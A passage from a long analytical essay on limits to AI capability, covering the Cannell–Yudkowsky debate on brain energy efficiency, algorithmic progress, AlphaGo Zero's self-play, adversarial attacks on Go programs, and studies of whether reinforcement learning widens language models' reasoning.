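| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.0185 eV | 34 million times |
| Digital multiplication, with energy recovery | 0.32 eV | 2 million times |
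| One reliable bit, with no energy recovery | 1 eV | 620,000 times |
| Graded multiplication by charged particles | 10,000 eV | 62 times |

Cannell answered that energy recovery requires reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, and that almost nobody is trying to build them. But he accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" instead of implying a limit on all computers. He also denied claiming that future inventors could never beat the brain.

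That concession matters more for the ceiling view than for the dispute about take-off. An AI that improves itself overnight has to use the chips it already has, so the limits of conventional chips apply to it. Over decades, people may build other kinds of machine that don't have those limits.

Published estimates of the brain's efficiency disagree even more widely. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's power use for computing and communication at only 1.26 times its Landauer limit, though it calls the limit only "a rough reference". *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies, whose eyes and visual neurons use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, 17 million times the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical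 best, because they use such complicated machinery to send a single bit.

These estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how much information the brain erases. The first estimate's limit of 2.37 watts implies about 8 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, or 8 million for every synaptic operation on Cannell's count. If thinking requires far fewer, a machine could do the same thinking with far less energy, even if every erasure in the brain were perfectly efficient.

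### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's analysis but didn't feel able to check it, so in April 2023 he announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. The contest attracted over a hundred detailed comments. In July, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he gave $150 each to Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and a user called spxtr, all of whom had disputed parts of Cannell's physics. Cannell helped pay for the prizes. Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, judged entries on whether they made new and substantial technical arguments, so the awards don't show who was right.

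The most concrete entry was a counterexample to Cannell's claim that sending a bit along an ordinary wire takes at least about 10 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Erdil suggested testing this on a real cable, and spxtr did the calculation for 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. If the input signal is 1 watt, 0.094 watts reach the far end and the rest turns into heat. The cable could still carry about 160 billion bits a second, so the heat comes to 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's minimum.

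If Cannell's formula for energy loss in wires were a law of physics, it should also hold for cables too thick to fit on a chip. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes explains why the wires on chips nevertheless use about as much energy as the formula predicts. Transistors need around 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about (500 ÷ 0.7)², or half a million, times more energy than they have to.

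To avoid this, engineers would need billions of microscopic voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at very low voltages. Byrnes knows of laboratory work on several such devices and sees no physical law against them, but he isn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for a commercial version. He also doubts that the dispute matters much for the risks of AI.

Oldenziel became much more sceptical of Cannell's physics and thought that counting energy use per nanometre of wire was probably invalid, but he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The evidence seems to support both judgements. Moving data dominates the energy use of present computers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, and the brain largely avoids this energy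 use by storing each connection's strength where it is used.

Even for conventional chips, nobody knows the practical limit precisely. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* uses a model to estimate that wiring alone would cap them at between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. The brain's 10¹³ synaptic operations per joule would be just below that range if each counted as one chip operation. If each is worth a hundred, as Cannell thinks possible, the brain would be well within it.

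### Machines with more power

If Cannell were right about all of this, the brain would make the best possible use of 10 watts, but an AI developer can use much more power. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, his first post in the 2023 exchange, replied that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Another pointed out that a bird may fly further than a jet on the same energy, but a jet is faster and carries passengers. Cannell agreed that energy wouldn't be a tight constraint on early AGI, though he expected it to become a larger part of the cost.

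A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 100 million brains. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip, the type that runs most AI, did about as much computing as a brain but used some 300 watts, so a gigawatt would run about 3 million of them. That number would fall to about 3,300 if every artificial brain had to fetch all its connection strengths from separate memory a hundred times a second, because each would then need about 300 kilowatts. Copies of the same mind can share the fetching, so the real number should fall between 3,300 and 3 million.

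Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that present chips will never support a superintelligence, because it would have to outdo a large population of humans while running on hardware much less energy-efficient than brains. This is a reasonable objection to simulating millions of brains on today's chips, but it is much weaker if a useful mind needs to do only part of what a brain does, or if chips improve.

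More power also allows a machine to run faster. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Cannell thinks they are slow because firing faster takes more energy. He estimates that a machine as efficient as the brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times as fast, and 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast. A machine the size of a skull would melt at that power, but machines can be larger. Electrical signals travel about 1.5 million times as fast as the quickest nerve impulses, so a machine running a thousand times as fast as a brain could be 150 metres across without signals taking longer to cross it, relative to its speed, than they take to cross a brain. The longer wires would use more energy, but a power station could supply that too.

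This fits the ceiling view's expectation that large gains need more resources, and it doesn't make the machine a new kind of mind. The disagreement is over whether those resources are hard to get, and Cannell's own estimates have become less restrictive over time. In 2023 he calculated that all the world's high-end AI chips, fewer than a million, could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day, roughly enough to train one human-level AI by his most demanding estimate. Genewein and colleagues report that computing per dollar has been growing by about 1.5 times a year and investment in AI hardware by about 2.5 times. If both rates held, the world's stock of AI computing would be about a hundred times larger by late 2026 than it was in 2023.

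### Algorithmic efficiency

Yudkowsky expected the largest reductions in the computing needed for intelligence to come from better software. Electronic circuits can perform a billion steps in sequence each second, whereas neurons can perform about a hundred, and he thought a good designer could use those long sequences to build intelligence with less total computing. Cannell answered that a chip that carries out one instruction at a time leaves almost all of its 100 billion transistors idle, and that the AI systems that work best do huge numbers of operations in parallel, as brains do. Later developments have mostly supported Cannell, but newer models also improve their answers by reasoning through a long series of steps, which gives Yudkowsky's view some support.

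Cannell argues more generally that evolution has tried out circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and has found similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then found much the same solution, neural networks, so a radically better one would have to be very hard to find. One critic thought this argument far weaker than the one about hardware, because Cannell gave no estimate of how well software for general reasoning could possibly perform. Cannell conceded that it was "softer and less quantitative", but said that his past predictions about AI supported it. Evolution has also been limited to designs that cells can grow from a fertilised egg, so it has never tested a mind that copies its memories or rewrites its own learning rule.

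Researchers can measure some of this progress in algorithmic efficiency, usually by tracking how much computing developers need to reach a fixed score. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. Studies of language models give similar or higher rates. The most recent estimate Genewein and colleagues cite, which Epoch AI published in December 2025, is about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold a year.

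These rates lead to very different futures if they continue:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Even the slowest rate would produce Yudkowsky's factor of a million in under thirteen years without changing the hardware. Most of the gains so far have come from many small improvements, which fits Cannell's view that progress is smooth, but smooth progress at this speed would still improve AI greatly in a decade.

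There are good reasons not to extrapolate these rates so far. They measure how much less computing is needed for tasks that AI could already do, and the first system to manage a task often uses far more than necessary. Savings on an old task may not carry over to harder ones. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but some of that decline comes from price competition. Rapid improvement can mean either that much remains to be found or that the early methods were poor.

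### What children and models learn from

People appear to learn from much less material than AI models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. Cannell estimates that GPT-4 trained on the equivalent of a thousand human lifetimes, at 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The total of 10 trillion tokens is perhaps 7.5 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many as the child heard.

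If words are the right thing to count, the human brain must have a far better way of learning than the one AI developers use. This favours the further-gains view, at least on whether there is room for improvement. A machine that read as much as GPT-4 and learned as much from each word as a child does would learn far more than present models can from the same text, which is more than any person could read in hundreds of lifetimes.

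But words are only a small part of what a child takes in. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a person receives about 10¹⁵ bits through the senses in a lifetime, roughly as much as the brain's synapses can store. That is about 125 terabytes, compared with about 40 for 10 trillion tokens of text. If all this data counts, people don't learn more efficiently than language models, and ability follows from experience and computing, as the ceiling view holds. However, people who are blind from birth receive only a fraction of this data and still learn to talk and reason as well as anyone else, so most of it can't be essential.

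Cannell's explanation is that brains and models make different tradeoffs. With the same total computing, a developer can train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network a hundredth that size for much longer. The large network learns more from each experience, while the small one accumulates more facts. That matches his impression in 2023 that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but reasoned less well than an expert. If he is right, the gap in data reflects different choices by developers and evolution, and isn't evidence that either could have had both advantages.

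Children may also start with useful knowledge that evolution built in, so they have less to learn. But the whole human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution is therefore more likely to supply a good way of learning than a large stock of facts. AI developers could copy that way of learning if they understood it, so this explanation leaves plenty of room for better software.

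### How far software could improve

One way to estimate how much software can still improve is to treat the brain as proof of what is possible. The returns parameter *r* can't provide this estimate. At 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, a brain performs 10²³ in a billion seconds. Each may be equivalent to up to a hundred ordinary operations, so Cannell estimates that everything a person learns by about age 30 takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

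He put GPT-4's training at about 10²⁵ operations. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, which would bring them to about 10²⁷ by late 2026. If a model trained on that scale were only as capable as an educated adult, the brain would be at least 100 to 10,000 times more efficient than the model, and software could improve by at least that much.

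This estimate could be too high or too low. Models know far more than any one person, so part of the extra computing went into knowledge that brains don't have, and the true gap may be smaller. But nothing suggests that a brain is the most efficient learner possible. It uses much of its computing to run a body, it sleeps a third of the time, and it can't choose the best order for its experiences.

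Yudkowsky distrusts all comparisons with the brain. In his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines himself arguing in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Nobody knows how many chip operations it takes to match a synapse, and an error of a factor of a hundred in either direction would change the conclusion.

Participants in the 2023 debate guessed at smaller gains. The commenter who expected a hundredfold improvement within a year thought software might provide a gain of ten to a thousand times before further progress required new hardware. Cannell wrote that he had found perhaps a few factors of ten of possible improvement, but that AI would need much of this just to reach a powerful AGI. If so, little would remain for improvement beyond that point.

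No law like Landauer's sets a minimum amount of computing for learning about the world. The theory behind AIXI describes the best possible behaviour but not how to approach it with the least computing, and mathematicians have rarely proved that a practical problem can't be solved much faster. The ultimate limit of software is therefore much less certain than the limit of hardware, and defenders of the ceiling view can't cite physics to support it.

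Even a reliable figure for the extra efficiency would not show how much ability it could add. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal step in capability takes several times as much effective computing as the last, exponential growth in computing produces only steady progress. If every step took ten times as much, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would add three steps. Whether that is a large gain in intelligence depends on what systems could do after those steps.

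## Game-playing systems that passed human knowledge

People have played Go for well over a thousand years, and generations have studied it full-time. In 2017 a program that had never seen a human game surpassed them all after a few days of practice. Yudkowsky used its successor, AlphaZero, to illustrate how much more efficient AI software could be than the brain's, writing that it "blew past all accumulated human knowledge about Go" in about a day. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that Go is too small a domain to show this.

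Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves each turn, so no computer can check every line of play.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained first on 30 million positions from experts' games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules.

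Its neural network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. At first both are worthless. The program improves them by repeating three steps:

1. Before each move, it explores lines of play that the network rates highly and uses the network to judge where they lead. It does this 1,600 times and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
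2. It plays a whole game against itself in this way and records who won.
3. It adjusts the network so that its first guesses are closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates are closer to the actual results.

A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. All of AlphaGo Zero's experience was therefore the kind a mind generates for itself, called *M* earlier.

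After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days and about 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days, on about 29 million games, also beat AlphaGo Master, the version that had defeated the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separate network for each game.

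*Learning to Play* reports that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner openings that Go players study, and then found non-standard ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts emerged inside AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games. So the programs seem to have learned much of what people knew about these games, and then more, without getting any of it from people.

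Training a Go program to about AlphaGo's level no longer takes a large company's hardware. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) did it from scratch in five months on seven graphics chips, without using search during training.

### How far above the best humans

Go and chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

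1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) gave Ke Jie a rating of about 3,700 and the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero almost 5,200. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would win about 9% of their games. At a difference of 1,500 points, Ke would win about one game in 5,600. This figure is very rough because the program's rating came mostly from games against other programs.

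No person has reached a chess rating of 2,900, while computer rating lists put Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, at around 3,600. The two scales match only loosely, but if they matched exactly, the best human would be expected to score less than 2% of the possible points against Stockfish.

Handicap games make the gap in Go look smaller. In 2018 Ke Jie lost to the Chinese program Fine Art despite a two-stone handicap, which let him place two stones before it moved. In 2019 Lee Sedol won one game and lost another against the Korean program HanDol with the same handicap. Today's programs are stronger, and professionals tend to estimate the gap at two or three stones.

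In an even game of Go, the player who moves second receives about seven points as compensation. If moving first is worth seven points, an extra turn is worth about 14, so a two-stone handicap is worth about 21 points, or 6% of the board. In chess, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without one of its knights.

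The best humans are therefore hopelessly behind in wins but not in territory. Hutter described this effect, in which a small improvement near the top of one scale looks enormous on another. Neither measure shows how far today's programs are from perfect play, so these figures are only a lower limit on how far play can improve beyond the human level.

### What professional Go players learned

If people can learn what the programs discovered, the programs can add ideas to human culture. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the move chosen by KataGo, a strong open-source program.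 If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance and the human's gave 49%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

The average score barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this could add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, players made these novel moves earlier, and the moves improved from about 0.61 points worse than other moves to about 0.09 points worse.

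Memorising the programs' moves probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Shin and colleagues left open whether novelty itself caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence that the programs caused it. Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. The review also reports a study in which the gains levelled off in less than two years and were larger for younger players.

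Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a weaker effect. He studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and concluded that AI had disrupted people's choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. But he concentrated on the first two moves of each game, while Shin and colleagues measured the quality of play across 60 moves, so both results could be right. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that professionals' moves had been drifting towards those of a program like AlphaGo Zero for 300 years, with a steep rise after 2017.

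That slow drift fits the ceiling view, since it suggests that AI sped up a process already under way. But the 66 flat years count against treating a plateau in human performance as a sign that little remains to be found. Professionals had nearly stopped improving, although much better play was possible and they were able to learn some of it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract AlphaZero's new chess knowledge directly. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Fewer than 2% of the patterns passed both tests.

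Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles of the same types. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

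Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. Later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which usually loses, but White comes out ahead because of that pawn move.

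Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and it used different puzzles before and after teaching. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves. Still, the results suggest that people can understand some of what AlphaZero found, which supports Deutsch's claim that human understanding has no fixed boundary. They don't show that people would have found it by themselves.

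In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep such discoveries after the machines are gone. Their 1,155 participants chose routes through a network of rewards, where the best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach much larger gains. In groups without machines, only one person in 600 discovered this strategy. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three programs that had learned it in five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. People copied it in all 15 groups, and nine groups still had it four generations later.

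In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions were too hard for people to learn and pass on (in Henrich's terms, α was too large). AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, may be an example outside games. Brinkmann and colleagues note that its success hasn't given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Machines may therefore accumulate some knowledge that people can use but can't learn.

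### A weakness that people can exploit

Programs that easily beat professionals can still lose to an unusual strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained to find positions that KataGo misjudges. The attacker builds a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save it.

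People can copy this strategy. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat KataGo and another leading program. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. A beginner probably couldn't do this, but even the best professionals normally can't beat these programs.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers still won 65% of their games against the version from December 2023. After further training, another attacker won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. These attackers won less often than the original attacker had against KataGo before this training, so the training may have reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

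This failure shows a limit of self-play. A program that practises only against itself seldom meets plans it would never try, so it can be very strong in ordinary positions and fail badly in unusual ones. A tradition with many players and styles should have fewer shared blind spots, but human players didn't discover this attack themselves and learned it from another program.

### How far the result carries over

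Cannell's first reply to Yudkowsky is that AlphaZero needed far more games than any person could play. A professional who played three games a day for 50 years would finish about 55,000, and AlphaGo Zero played about 90 times that many in its first three days. This is a good argument against the idea that AlphaGo Zero learned more from each game than a brain does.

It works less well as a defence of the ceiling view, which compares AI with a whole culture. If two million people each play one game a week, they play 52 million games a year between them, more than AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. Over its history, humanity has certainly played far more. Most of those games were poor and nobody recorded them, but *s* in Cannell's relation represents that loss. The program kept what it learned in one network, searched carefully before every move, and surpassed human play with fewer games in total.

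Cannell also argues that Go is so simple that a very small program can predict exactly what each move does to the board. A small, fast network therefore plays it well, and most of a brain-sized network would be wasted on it. He argues that the real world is so complex that larger networks keep helping. A commenter objected that machines also became superhuman at the video game Dota 2, which is much more complicated than Go. Cannell answered that a single cheap processor core can simulate Dota 2 perfectly, and suggested driving as a better test. Waymo has since reported far fewer injury crashes for its driverless taxis than for human drivers in the same areas, but driving more safely than humans is not the same as developing a body of knowledge that surpasses theirs.

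*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned to play without predefined rules, so having perfect rules matters less than it may seem. But MuZero still practised in games where a computer applied the rules correctly and determined the winner. In most of science, ideas can be checked only against the world itself, which is slow. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second in its first three days. If each game were a laboratory experiment that took a day, 1,000 laboratories would need over 13 years to do as many.

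For the result to carry over to an open-ended field, a system would need fast, reliable feedback from either an accurate simulation or very many real trials. It would need a way to improve on its first ideas when nobody can list the possible moves. Its training would also have to cover the unusual situations that matter, because a drug or a bridge can fail in one the system never trained on. What it learned would have to help in other fields, whereas AlphaZero's chess network was no use for Go.

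The results in Go and chess are consistent with the ceiling view, which predicts that machines will pass humans in small, closed worlds. But Go rules out the stronger claim that a machine must absorb a human tradition before it can surpass it. Mathematics and programming are the most promising places to look for the same result on a larger scale, because computers can check results there too, and developers already use reinforcement learning in both to train language models.

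## General-purpose AI models beyond their human training data

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules of Go, a language model learns by predicting the next word in trillions of words that people wrote. Nearly all the knowledge in the resulting model, called a base model, comes from human culture. If the ceiling view is right, models like this will draw on what people know and extend it step by step, at a pace that follows from their computing and experience.

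General-purpose AI models are the hardest test of the two views. They work in so many fields that nobody can dismiss their results as belonging to a small, closed world, as Cannell did with results in Go. But they start with so much human knowledge that it is hard to tell what they have added to it.

### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that these models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to treat them mainly as minds. A market price, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, although none of them knows all of it. A language model does something similar for text, so someone who asks it for a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

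One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), points out that an idea can pass from one mind to another only through some outward form, such as speech or a diagram. A cultural technology changes how that happens. He describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval".

According to Farrell and colleagues, such technologies are useful only because people also act on the world, notice when their beliefs are wrong and come up with new ones. Without that, there would be nothing worth copying. They accept that a machine might do this one day, but in early 2025 they thought that existing systems were very far from it and that making language models larger wouldn't help.

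This is close to what Cannell believes, and it doesn't make the models unimportant. Advances in printing helped to bring about the Enlightenment, and Farrell and colleagues think that models might reveal connections between fields that no single person could see. But their account describes learning from text better than the training that comes next, in which developers have models practise on problems and reward them when a program confirms their answer. People may have written the problem and its answer, but the model has to work out the solution itself.

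### Practice and repeated attempts

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to the same problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Models score much higher after this training, which could mean two things. They may have learned to solve problems that they couldn't solve before, or they may now find reliably what they used to find only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of success each time, its chance of at least one success is

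1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average score from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the base model scores about 96% and the trained model only 50%. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

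Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models eventually solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because for 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that a base model rarely got right, at least one of its solutions had sound reasoning.

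Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model. It raised scores at every number of attempts, so the trained model could solve problems that its base model could not. These models learned new things from a teacher but not from practising alone, which is what someone who thinks culture is special would expect.

However, a model limited to solutions its base model can already find may still go beyond what people have written. A solution that a base model finds once in a thousand attempts may combine ideas in a way that no person ever has. The number of attempts allowed also matters. A machine that chose Go moves at random would eventually play a superb game, but that wouldn't mean AlphaGo Zero's skill had been there from the start. If only one of 250 moves were good each time, the machine's chance of finding 50 good moves in a row would be about one in 10¹²⁰.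 Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would solve any problem given enough attempts, but their argument relies on their base models needing only hundreds or a few thousand.

### Experiments that found new abilities

To show that practice can add to a model's abilities, researchers need a task that the base model fails even with many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in training. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed in all 128 attempts.

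Rewarding only complete solutions from the start failed, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a solution passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions, so they switched to rewarding only complete ones. For around 450 more steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then it suddenly improved until it solved practically every puzzle in the family.

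Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what a model learns during such a change. They taught a model rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to one letter, and on the harder problems it had too little space to apply the rules one at a time. Before practice, it solved only 17.5% of these problems even with 1,024 attempts, and none in the two hardest groups.

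During practice, the model first got better at applying the original rules, then began to combine them, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". It kept finding valid shortcuts like this, and by the end most of those it used were ones it had found earlier. After practice, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits.

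The model makes a discovery, keeps it and builds on it, which looks like accumulation inside a single mind, although it knew every rule that went into the shortcuts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) also found that models could reuse familiar steps in new arrangements. After training on a puzzle that involves combining several numbers to reach a target, the models succeeded with more numbers than in training and with kinds of expression they hadn't practised.

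Models do much worse when a problem needs a new kind of approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems where a familiar method doesn't work, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases, even after training greatly improved the models on ordinary problems. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation of bouncing balls. Their models handled some harder versions and combinations of what they had practised, but struggled with problems that needed an unconventional idea, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever.

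### The dispute in 2026

Later work has corrected both sides. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine trained models at the usual limits on answer length, checking whether each beat its base model when given few attempts but lost to it when given many. Only one model met his statistical standard for this pattern, and only narrowly. That result didn't survive a correction for testing several models. The length limit distorts the comparison because base models tend to write more. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

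With more space and new problems, two small models did fall behind their base model after between 10 and 60 attempts, while two larger ones didn't. Chen Yang traced the loss to the 2–3% of problems on which a trained model settles on one wrong answer and keeps repeating it. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, training helped with hard problems. The narrowing in some models therefore comes from repeated wrong answers on a small share of problems, not from a general loss of ability.

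*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compares 20 trained models with their starting models, which could all already reason at length. It divides each gain into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Only a trained model had solved 144 of the physics problems, but just 3.5% of these held up when Shan Yang reran the models or read the solutions.

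*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test with the same result. Training had corrected a model's answers to 29 school mathematics questions, but the base model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives the most useful explanation of these conflicting results. It argues that the effect of practice depends on whether the base model can already carry out each step of a solution separately, and whether it ever puts a whole solution together.

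| Can the model do each step? | Does it ever produce a whole solution? | What practice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Make success more frequent |
| Yes | Rarely or never | Teach a new combination, provided that it has some successes to learn from |
| No | No | Very little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

Most of the models in Yue's study were probably in the first row, and the puzzle-solving model was in a lower row until partial credit helped it reach its first successes. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step still failed to improve if they never produced a whole solution during practice. Training them on a modest number of worked combinations was enough for them to start improving.

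*Select and Improve* (2026) supports this. Models that had seen examples with two linked parts learned through practice to solve problems with up to five linked parts, while models that had seen only separate parts didn't improve. But Qu also cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned to combine two functions without having seen such a combination, so such examples may not always be necessary.

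Other researchers disagree about whether the obstacle is permanent. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning solved few of a set of problems that base models had failed to solve. It attributes this to models not exploring enough approaches, rather than to an inability to learn. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models scored higher, with both one attempt and 256, after a teacher helped them with problems near or beyond their limit and they then practiced. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems widens the range of problems models can solve but makes them forget some easy ones. The gain is easier to see on unfamiliar kinds of problems, where models forget less.

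None of these experiments used the largest models, which developers train with far more computing power. For small models, the evidence suggests that practice mostly improves reliability, sometimes teaches new combinations of known steps, and rarely produces a new kind of approach. These findings are consistent with the ceiling view. People also extend mathematics largely by combining known steps, and they do better with a teacher. But these models could still add to human knowledge, because a long chain of new combinations can lead to results very different from its starting point.

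### Whether the gains are broad

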